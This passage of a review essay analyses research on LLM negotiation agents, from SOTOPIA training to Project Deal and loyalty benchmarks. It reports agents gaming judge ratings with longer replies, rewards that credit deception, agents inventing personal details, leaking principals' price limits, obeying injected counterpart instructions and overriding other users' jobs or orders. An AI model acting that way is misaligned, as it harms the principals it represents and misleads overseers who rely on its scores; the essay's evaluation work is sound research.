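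This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the gap appeared during imitation, when the researchers selected less strictly. Imitation raised the gap from 0.36 to 1.27, and self-reinforcement then added only 0.15. Mistral imitated GPT-4, which was also the judge, so it may have picked up phrases that GPT-4 associates with success without learning the skill behind them. That would explain why the gap was larger for Mistral than for GPT-4, which uses the same phrases more competently. The study doesn't test this directly, but repeating the training with a judge from another company would help.

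The judge also became worse at telling the trained model's good conversations from its bad ones. The correlation between its ratings and people's fell from 0.76 for untrained Mistral to 0.58 for the fully trained model. If this correlation keeps falling, further training on the judge's ratings would be less and less useful. Adding the same amount to every score would not have caused this problem, because the judge would still have selected the right conversations.

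Human raters did see clear, statistically significant gains on three ratings that the researchers hadn't used for selection. Believability rose from 5.25 to 7.30, relationship from −0.64 to 1.27, and social rules from −1.57 to −0.46. Some of this improvement was probably basic competence, because an agent that barely responds can't do much for a relationship. In a separate scenario about preventing a violent attack, untrained Mistral participated properly in only 22% of its conversations.

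### What the partner gained

The last column of the table is the most relevant to cooperation. As Mistral's score rose, the score of its partner, GPT-3.5, rose even more. The score people gave GPT-3.5 rose by 2.57 points, from 2.98 to 5.55, although Mistral was trained only for its own goals.

People gave the small trained model and its partner a combined score of 9.84, compared with 8.89 for GPT-4 and its partner. Someone who wanted the most effective representative would still choose GPT-4, but someone who cared about both parties might prefer the trained model.

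Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the pairs had become more likely to reach agreements that satisfied both sides. This fits the comparison with untrained Mistral, where both scores rose. The comparison with GPT-4 could also mean that the trained model gave way to its partner, because it scored 0.96 lower than GPT-4 while its partner scored 1.91 higher. Ratings out of 10 can't distinguish between these explanations because a compromise can raise the total without any joint gain, as with the antique chair.

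The scenarios may explain why selfish training helped the partner. When most disagreements have a solution that suits both sides, an agent can usually achieve its goal by finding that solution. The same training might have a different effect in a sale, where a better price for one side is worse for the other.

### Giving credit to individual utterances

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't identify which remarks helped. A tactless opening may earn a high reward because the agent recovered later, and a good proposal may earn a low one because the talks then broke down. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, therefore had GPT-4o read finished conversations and judge how much each utterance contributed to the result. The reward for an utterance is

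r = G × A

where G is the agent's goal-completion score for the episode and A is the utterance's share of credit, from 0 to 1. If G is 9, an utterance with full credit earns 9, one with a third of the credit earns 3, and an irrelevant one earns nothing. If the same utterances had the same credit in a conversation that scored 3, they would earn 3, 1 and 0. The shares don't have to add up to 1, so several utterances can each earn full credit.

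The formula rewards any tactic that works, including deception. Yu and colleagues give the example of a misleading claim that helps a negotiator get a better deal. Such a claim would earn a high reward if GPT-4o judged that it had contributed to the result. They acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

Each utterance's overall reward is the average of its rewards for the goal, the relationship and knowledge, which are calculated in similar ways and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An utterance that scores 0.9 for the goal, 0.6 for the relationship and 0.3 for knowledge gets 0.6 overall. One that scores 0.9 for the goal and 0 for the other two gets 0.3.

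GPT-4o can assign credit only after a conversation has ended, but the model being trained needs feedback on each new reply. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict the reward from the conversation so far. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate GPT-4o's conversations and improved it by reinforcement learning. At a given point in a conversation, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

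The trained agent outperformed the imitation model only when GPT-4o could see how the conversation ended before assigning credit. On hard tasks, with the imitation model as its partner, that agent scored 7.81. When GPT-4o assigned credit without seeing what happened next, the resulting agent scored 6.69, slightly below the imitation model's 6.76.

With GPT-4o as the partner and judge, the trained agent scored 7.17 on hard tasks and 8.31 across all tasks, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and one rival training method (8.41) scored higher across all tasks. The agent's 0.20-point lead over GPT-4o on hard tasks is small, and repeated runs can differ by about as much. In another of the study's tests, the same agent scored 7.39 on hard tasks with the same partner and judge.

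### Whether several ratings are harder to game

Yu and colleagues argue that combining ratings reduces reward hacking. Each rating measures a different aspect of a good conversation, so a trick that raises one should raise the total reward less when the others also count. They also found that the combined reward varied less than any single one, which should give the reward model a steadier training signal.

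Four of the researchers' colleagues rated conversations without knowing which method had produced each agent. The table compares the judge's goal-completion scores with these human ratings.

| Training method | Score from GPT-4o | Score from people | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Utterance rewards, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
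| Utterance rewards, three ratings | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

The correlation supports the researchers' argument, because the judge and people agreed more about which of the final agent's conversations were better, but the average scores don't support it. Adding the relationship and knowledge ratings raised the judge's average score by 0.60 and people's by only 0.09, which widened the gap between them. Part of the difference may be due to sampling, since the judge's averages seem to cover all 140 hard conversations and people rated only 28 per method. Still, people's scores improved mostly when the researchers began rewarding individual utterances, and hardly at all when they added the extra ratings.

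Averaging ratings reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If three ratings have equal error variance and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error variance of their average is (1 + 2ρ)/3 times that of a single rating. Averaging therefore cuts the variance to a third if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it if they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). GPT-4o supplied all three ratings here, so the same misleading features could easily have raised all of them. One result suggests that the ratings overlap, since an agent trained only on the relationship rating scored 7.24 for goal completion on hard tasks, about the same as one trained only on the goal rating (7.21). Good relationships may help agents achieve their goals, or GPT-4o may rate any pleasant conversation highly on both.

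Yu and colleagues ran two more tests for reward hacking. When they varied the partner, the trained agent scored 0.17 to 1.48 points higher for goal completion than the imitation model with all five partners. They also varied the judge, and all five judges scored the trained agent higher, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. These results make it unlikely that the agent had only learned to exploit one partner or one judge, but they can't rule out a weakness that the judges share. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, the agent's average over all seven dimensions was lower than the imitation model's (3.24 against 3.35).

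Length is one feature that several judges might overrate. The imitation model used 37 words per utterance, the agent trained on the goal alone used 52, and the agent trained on three ratings used 77. Yu and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of richer conversation, which may be partly right. But Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar model produce lengthy answers with no better strategy. When they added a penalty for length, the model used less than half as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and its score on hard tasks rose from 7.46 to 7.85. A fair test of Yu and colleagues' agent would limit it and the model it is compared with to the same number of words.

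Secret-keeping, which the reward left out, got worse. On all tasks, the score for secrets was −0.06 for the agent trained on the goal alone and −0.61 for the agent trained on three ratings. Training on relationship alone or knowledge alone didn't have this effect. The agent may have learned that sharing secrets makes the other character friendlier and more forthcoming. The drop is small on a scale that runs to −10, and judge models are poor at rating secrets. But three other weightings of the same ratings produced even lower scores, down to −1.31, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Adding ratings to the reward therefore doesn't stop a model from neglecting what the reward still leaves out. Keeping secrets matters a great deal for an agent that knows its principal's reservation value.

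Yu and colleagues don't report how the agent's partners scored. The judge's relationship rating on hard tasks rose from 2.49 to 3.41, which suggests that partners weren't obviously worse off. But the rating could rise even if partners got worse deals, for example if a charming seller persuaded a buyer to pay too much.

### Teaching agents to look for trades

*SOTOPIA-Ω* aims more directly at joint gain. To break the deadlocks they had seen between copies of GPT-4, Zhang, Liu and colleagues applied a procedure from negotiation theory to the training conversations. When a conversation stalled, each agent listed its interests, guessed what the other cared less about, made a proposal, and revised it in response to the other's. The researchers then trained small models on the resulting conversations.

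When Mistral-7B trained this way talked to a copy of itself on hard tasks, the two sides averaged 7.28 for goal completion, compared with 6.66 for two copies of GPT-4. The average covers both participants, so the improvement can't have come from one side simply taking points from the other. The average was lower, at 6.89, for models trained on conversations where only one side used the procedure.

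But these averages are GPT-4's ratings, and a model's ratings can overstate a joint gain, as one training conversation shows. Hendrick wants his friend Ethan to give $500 to a charity, but Ethan has only $300 to spare. Following the procedure, the agents discussed making Ethan a co-chair and using his software skills. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the conversation and rated its own progress towards the goals, and that rating rose from 7.0 to 8.3. This could be an excellent solution in a real negotiation, but the scenario doesn't specify whether Ethan wants to be a co-chair. The procedure has agents define their own interests and how much each one matters, so they can create an apparent joint gain by inventing something to trade.

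### From judge ratings to measured payoffs

Wang, Li and colleagues' adaptive reasoning method trains a model to choose how much to reason before each reply. The options range from answering at once to simulating the results of several strategies. The reward depends on how much a reply advances the agent's goal, as scored by a judge model. The trained models reasoned most in the first few turns and when neither side had achieved its goal. Three human raters preferred their conversations to those of three other trained models on goals, relationships and material benefits.

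A test outside SOTOPIA provides more useful evidence. The researchers had the models, without further training, play two games, a sale and an ultimatum game, against GPT-4o. They reported the model's own profit and the total, and the difference is the counterpart's profit.

| Model and game | Own profit, untrained | Own profit, trained | Counterpart's profit, untrained | Counterpart's profit, trained |
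|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sale | 11.90 | 17.94 | 1.97 | 6.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sale | 3.12 | 15.57 | 0.70 | 8.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ultimatum | 14.23 | 35.71 | 18.45 | 43.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ultimatum | 14.43 | 34.91 | 7.98 | 41.51 |

Both sides did better in every case, and these figures don't depend on a judge's opinion. In the ultimatum game, the partner gained more from the training than the trained model did. Training models on a judge's ratings of their own success therefore improved results in new games without making the models exploit their partners.

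It is less clear that the models became more cooperative. The sum in an ultimatum game is fixed, so the total can rise only if the players agree more often, and even a purely selfish player prefers a deal to nothing. The untrained models were small and failed often, so they could have improved a lot through basic competence alone. Adapting the amount of reasoning contributed little. Qwen trained with an ordinary form of reinforcement learning reached a total of 76.88 in the ultimatum game, compared with 79.23 for the adaptive version. Neither game lets players trade items they value differently, so the results don't show whether the training would help two agents turn a 13-point division of books, hats and balls into a 19-point one.

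## Agents acting for real or simulated users

Accepting a poor price in a role-play loses nobody any money, but an agent acting for a principal loses the principal's money, so behaviour that would look considerate in SOTOPIA may be a failure to do the job. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent that ran a small shop into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A measure based only on what customers received would rate this agent as extremely cooperative.

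Evaluators of agents that act for real or simulated users need to know whose money or privacy an agent gave up, and whether that person would have agreed to it.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran in its San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee's answers went into their agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the employee it represented later received that sum as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

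The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program picked agents at random, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They couldn't consult their principals.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four. The real market was one of the two all-Opus ones, and its agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

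In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. An analysis of all 782 deals in the four markets found that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are fairly large relative to the median price of $12, and they match what simulated bargaining would predict, at least for models from one company. Anthropic cautions that the completed sales weren't a random sample, so Opus may have looked better partly because it found better opportunities.

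The extra deals don't show that Opus created more joint gain, because an Opus agent may have reached a buyer before a Haiku agent did. If the stronger model had made many more deals possible, the all-Opus markets should have had more deals. But the real market, which was all-Opus, had 186, slightly below the average of about 196 across all four markets.

The sale of a folding bicycle illustrates the price differences. With Opus on both sides, the seller asked for $75, the buyer offered $55, and they settled halfway, at $65. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, the price was $38. The buyer gained the $27 that the seller lost, so the joint gain was the same. Someone who saw only the second deal might have thought the selling agent was kind, even though it got a worse price for the bicycle's owner.

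### Whether people noticed a weaker agent

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their overall result with Opus higher and 11 ranked their result with Haiku higher. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and warned that such inequality could go unseen in real markets.

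The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The 17 to 11 split leans towards Opus, and with so few people the test would probably have missed a moderate preference. The fairness scale may also have hidden a difference. If its two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a strong agent would have moved the rating towards one end when buying and the other when selling, leaving the average near 4. Someone who is glad to have a snowboard may also not care much about $3. The survey does support the methodological point that evaluators can't rely on principals' satisfaction to find out whether their agents bargained well.

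### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants wanted a tough negotiator. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Another participant wanted his agent to seem nice because it was dealing with his coworkers, and he also wanted it to help them take up hobbies.

Claude read the interviews and classified the instructions as aggressive or not. Sellers with aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid.

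This seems to conflict with laboratory studies, where a cooperative or competitive persona changed prices a great deal. The results may differ partly because the participants chose their own instructions, while laboratory researchers assign them. People who asked for toughness may have differed in other ways, for example by offering goods that were harder to sell.

The trial was also too small to show whether instructions affected the results. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778), which implies a margin of error of roughly plus or minus $4. The advantage of having Opus as a buyer was $2.45, well within that margin. Anthropic's remark that instructions "didn't really matter" is therefore too strong. Anthropic also acknowledges that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

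The sequel, Project Swap, tested this more thoroughly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the results more than the instructions did, though the instructions may still have had some effect.

The participants in Project Deal were all volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money their employer had given them. Anthropic describes them as self-selected and notes that it hadn't made the market especially competitive. Strangers with more at stake might give their agents different instructions and meet less friendly counterparts.

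### Agents that know too little about their users

In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The deal looked good given the information either agent had.

In Project Swap, missing information about users limited the market more than the agents' trading did. Anthropic considers the agents' 61% match with their users' rankings surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. But if two agents each believe a swap would give their own user the better book, and each is right 61% of the time with independent errors, both users will prefer the swap in only 37% of cases (0.61 × 0.61), and both will regret it in 15%. The real figures were probably better, because agents can concentrate on swaps they are confident about. Even so, a deal that is Pareto-optimal by the agents' rankings may leave both users worse off.

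Agents sometimes invented details to fill gaps in what they knew. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. In the long exchange that followed, another employee's agent apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy "moving into my new place", where it now had an interesting chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online instead of acting as an agent for one. The two agents still agreed on a date, and the employees met that day with the dog.

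The invented story did no harm here, and in a role-play it might even have earned credit for believability. A principal has more reason to worry about such a story, because a counterpart may act on it and the principal may have to answer for it.

### Completed tasks and poor deals

Researchers who want to measure how well an agent served its user need to know what the user wanted, which is easier with simulated users. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) has two tasks, one in which an agent buys a product for its user from a seller's agent, and another in which it manages its user's calendar and handles a meeting request. In both tasks, there is always a range of outcomes that both sides would accept.

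The benchmark's measure of results, called outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent obtained for its user. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $98 gives the buyer's agent

(100 − 98) / (100 − 60) = 0.05

while a price of $70 gives it 0.75. Joint gain is $40 in both cases, so a score for efficiency couldn't tell them apart. In the calendar task, the other side's preferences are the reverse of the user's, so no change of time can please both. The agents' only shared interest is in finding some time when both are free.

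A good result may be luck, since an agent that accepts the first offer will do well if that offer is generous. The second measure, due diligence, therefore compares the agent's action at each step with the action that a fixed set of rules would prescribe in the same situation. Under those rules, an agent gathers the relevant information first, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only after better options have run out.

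The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against a Gemini 3 Flash agent. The agents completed nearly every task. In the calendar task, they ended up below the midpoint on average, closer to the times the other side preferred. In the sales, their scores were at or near zero, meaning they bought at almost the highest price their users would pay.

These buyers did much worse than those in the Yale team's bilateral-trade tournament, where even the weakest kept 24% of the surplus. The setup may explain part of the gap. Microsoft's sellers always opened above the buyer's limit, and a buyer that treats the limit as its target will stop bargaining as soon as the price drops below it. In its prompt, the Yale team advised agents to open aggressively.

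Microsoft Research also tried telling agents to consult every source of information and push for the best result. This raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the sales task, but barely helped GPT-4.1. If the agents had conceded only because nobody had asked them to bargain, the instruction should have helped more. Weak bargaining or a habit of accommodation probably accounts for much of the remaining shortfall. In Microsoft's earlier simulated marketplace, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

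Neither the outcome measure nor the due diligence measure rewards consideration for the other side. An agent that proposed a time halfway between the two sides' preferences, because its user wanted to stay on good terms with a colleague, would lose points on both. This scoring is appropriate when the user has asked only for the best time. The benchmark therefore tests how well an agent advocates for its user, and a low score is not evidence that the agent is disposed to cooperate.

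### Consent and confidential information

A human agent can get a good price and still betray a client, for instance by revealing the client's medical condition. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark based on the duties that American agency law places on people who act for others. It covers disputes over refunds and medical bills, sales between individuals, and other everyday negotiations.

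The agent's instructions set a price it may accept on its own and a lower limit it must never go below. For offers between the two, it must ask its simulated principal first. Some documents also need the principal's approval, and the agent's notes include private facts that a counterpart might try to obtain. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens the limit after the conversation has begun. In 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists.

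Fixed rules control the counterpart's offers, so the agent loses a definite amount by revealing information. If the agent discloses its limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and won't change the offer. Liu wrote a rule-based agent that asked before accepting and never disclosed anything confidential. It kept 70% of the surplus available to a faithful agent, but none after Liu added one sentence revealing its limit.

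In one episode, an internet provider had offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent, which ran on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for $165 but threatened to complain if they couldn't agree on at least $145, and the provider paid $145.

A negotiation counts as a faithful success if the agent reaches the correct outcome, which can mean walking away when no acceptable deal exists, stays within its authority, and keeps its principal's confidences. The careful agent achieved this in 92% of scenarios, and seventeen language models did so in 6% to 75%. The models told the counterpart their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, and all but one revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Of the agreements reached after a principal had tightened the limit, 13% met only the old limit.

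Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of duty. Agreement rates were still somewhat informative, because models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes. But a principal who learns only that the agent has made a deal can't tell whether it involved a breach.

Breaches were more common when the counterpart tried to manipulate the agent. In some versions, the counterpart's message contained an instruction disguised as an official check, such as a demand for the customer's passport number. An agent that obeys such an instruction looks accommodating but has mistaken the counterpart for its principal. These instructions raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points, far more than false urgency or invented legal limits did. Depending on the model, agents obeyed in 5% to 57% of the episodes in which the instruction appeared.

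These figures are probably a poor guide to leading models. Liu tested only open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, and switched off extended reasoning or kept it low. The counterpart is also harsher than most current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit even when they know it.

Guarding against disclosure also has drawbacks. Protective instructions from another benchmark reduced one model's breaches, but they lowered its agreement rate from 59% to 26% and its rate of faithful success by 7 points. Bargaining theory suggests that revealing a limit is almost always a mistake when only a price is at stake, but that two agents dividing books, hats and balls need to learn what each other values. A loyal agent that has learned to reveal nothing may therefore miss the trade that would best serve its principal.

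### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Loyal agents may also do badly as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied simulated users who share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single coordinator serving all the users with separate agents for each user that could message each other. Most groups had 4 to 16 users, though the clinic had up to 52 callers.

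In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens of model output, but their shared budget was 100 million. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total. In another, programmers' agents competed to get corrections into shared software before a deadline. In a clinic scenario, every appointment was already taken, so an agent with an urgent patient had to move a routine one.

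| Environment | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The fourth environment involved group orders and bookings in which one user made a specific request. Some requests were generous, such as asking to pay more than an even share so that others could pay less. The coordinator fulfilled them about twice as often as separate agents did.

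The details mostly suggest that these gaps have causes other than selfishness. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the requesting user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order often checked out before the message had entered its context, the text it was working from. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule. Selfish agents would have had little reason to change the order after reading the messages.

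Some of the clinic's failures had little to do with other agents. Agents often offered an urgent patient a waiting list or a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions that mostly told them to insist on a visit that day, and to book it before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's original score. Communication didn't reliably help. Opus 5 agents did better in the clinic without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), though the agents without direct messages could still read shared notes about patients.

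A coordinator isn't a neutral standard of comparison, because it sees every user's request at once. It has the same advantage as the single model that wrote both sides of SOTOPIA's conversations, and it doesn't need anyone's consent. It can also serve an individual user badly. If the budget covers a third of the work, the best plan for the group may give nothing to a researcher with low-priority jobs, who might reasonably prefer their own agent.

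Measuring cooperation by the group score can reward aggression. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores than episodes of the same scenario without it, presumably because more valuable jobs replaced some low-value ones.

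Claude agents behaved worse in the group orders. Opus 5 agents changed an order against someone's request at least once in 72% of episodes. In 58%, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support, like the invented new home in Project Deal. Opus 5 identified those claims, and the researchers didn't check its labels against human judgement.

Products already put agents in this position. In a later summary, Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group cart.

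### What an agent owes its counterpart

Microsoft Research and Liu both start from the view that an agent works for its principal. They compare the agent to a lawyer, an estate agent or a financial adviser, who owes a client care, loyalty and confidentiality. The main argument for this view is that delegation depends on it, because few people would let an agent spend their money if it might decide the seller needed the money more. The seller can also have an agent.

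Paliskara and colleagues suggest instead that developers look into training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. Their results give some reason for this, because a group can waste most of its shared resources even when every user's agent acts sensibly.

The two views conflict in the example of the book, hats and balls. If agent B lets A have the book, B's principal loses one point and A's gains four. An agent that is loyal only to its principal should hold out for the book, even though the total then falls from 19 points to 16. An agent that weighs the other side's welfare should give it up, although its principal, not the agent, loses the point. Being better at finding trades would not remove this disagreement, because the 10–9 and 6–10 deals are both Pareto-optimal.

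Often the principal could decide how generous the agent should be. The Anthropic employee who asked his agent to be nice and help his coworkers had in effect told it to give some weight to the other side, so a concession on his behalf would have been loyal. Liu's benchmark already lets an agent ask the principal before accepting a price, and the agent could ask how generous to be in the same way. A cautious default would be to look hard for trades that help both sides, and to give up the principal's gains only with permission.

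A client's permission doesn't justify everything, however. Fraud is still unacceptable when a client requests it, and a negotiation may harm people who have no agent in it. Current loyalty benchmarks are weak on this point. Liu includes honesty among the five duties but leaves it out of the measure of faithful success, and the published results include no check for false claims to the counterpart, so an agent could get a good refund by lying and still count as faithful.

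Even a loyal agent can get its user a worse deal if it is weaker than the other side's agent. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though every agent may have been trying its best for its user. The goods differed between these groups, so the models don't explain the whole gap, but the controlled price comparisons show a difference in the same direction.

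Some writers look for a remedy in the market's rules. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Kulveit (2025) argues that giving everyone a loyal AI representative would help only marginally, partly because states and corporations pursue their own goals. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents' deals could reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. Good rules could protect the other party without requiring an agent to be disloyal to its own user, but they can't settle how an agent should act in a private conversation that nobody will review.

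### What laboratory scenarios leave out

Several laboratory findings also hold when agents act for real or simulated users. Stronger models still get better prices from weaker ones, and one side can still do very badly even when the agreement rate is high. It is less clear whether instructions have the same effect. The trials also include causes of failure that standard two-party scenarios are designed to exclude.

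| Feature of real use | Typical laboratory scenario | What happened when researchers included it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must find out what its user wants | States the goal in full | Anthropic's agents matched their users on 61% of pairs of books |
| The agent chooses whom to deal with | Assigns one counterpart | In the real market that Anthropic ran, 186 deals came from over 500 listed items |
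| The user can approve a step or change the limit | Fixes the instructions at the start | In Liu's tests, 13% of later agreements met only the old limit |
| Messages arrive while agents are acting | Makes agents take strict turns | Paliskara and colleagues found the request in the ordering agent's context in only 47–67% of group orders |

Walking away from a two-party negotiation with a bargaining zone wastes the surplus, but an agent in a market may walk away because someone else has a better offer. Most of the items in Project Deal went unsold, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone bargained badly. Researchers can't compute an agreement rate comparable to the supply-chain study's 99% for such a market, because they don't know which possible pairs had a deal worth making.

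The trials with real people lack some of these features too. Agents in Project Deal couldn't consult their principals, and Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend this for real use. It also warns that companies may learn to design offers that attract AI agents, or try to trick agents into revealing information. Neither was a serious threat among colleagues. The simulated studies include manipulation and consent, but simulated users can't be disappointed by a book or embarrassed in front of a coworker. Researchers could combine the two approaches by letting real participants set how much weight their agent gives the other side's interests, assigning some of them a different setting at random, and asking both parties afterwards whether they would deal with each other again.
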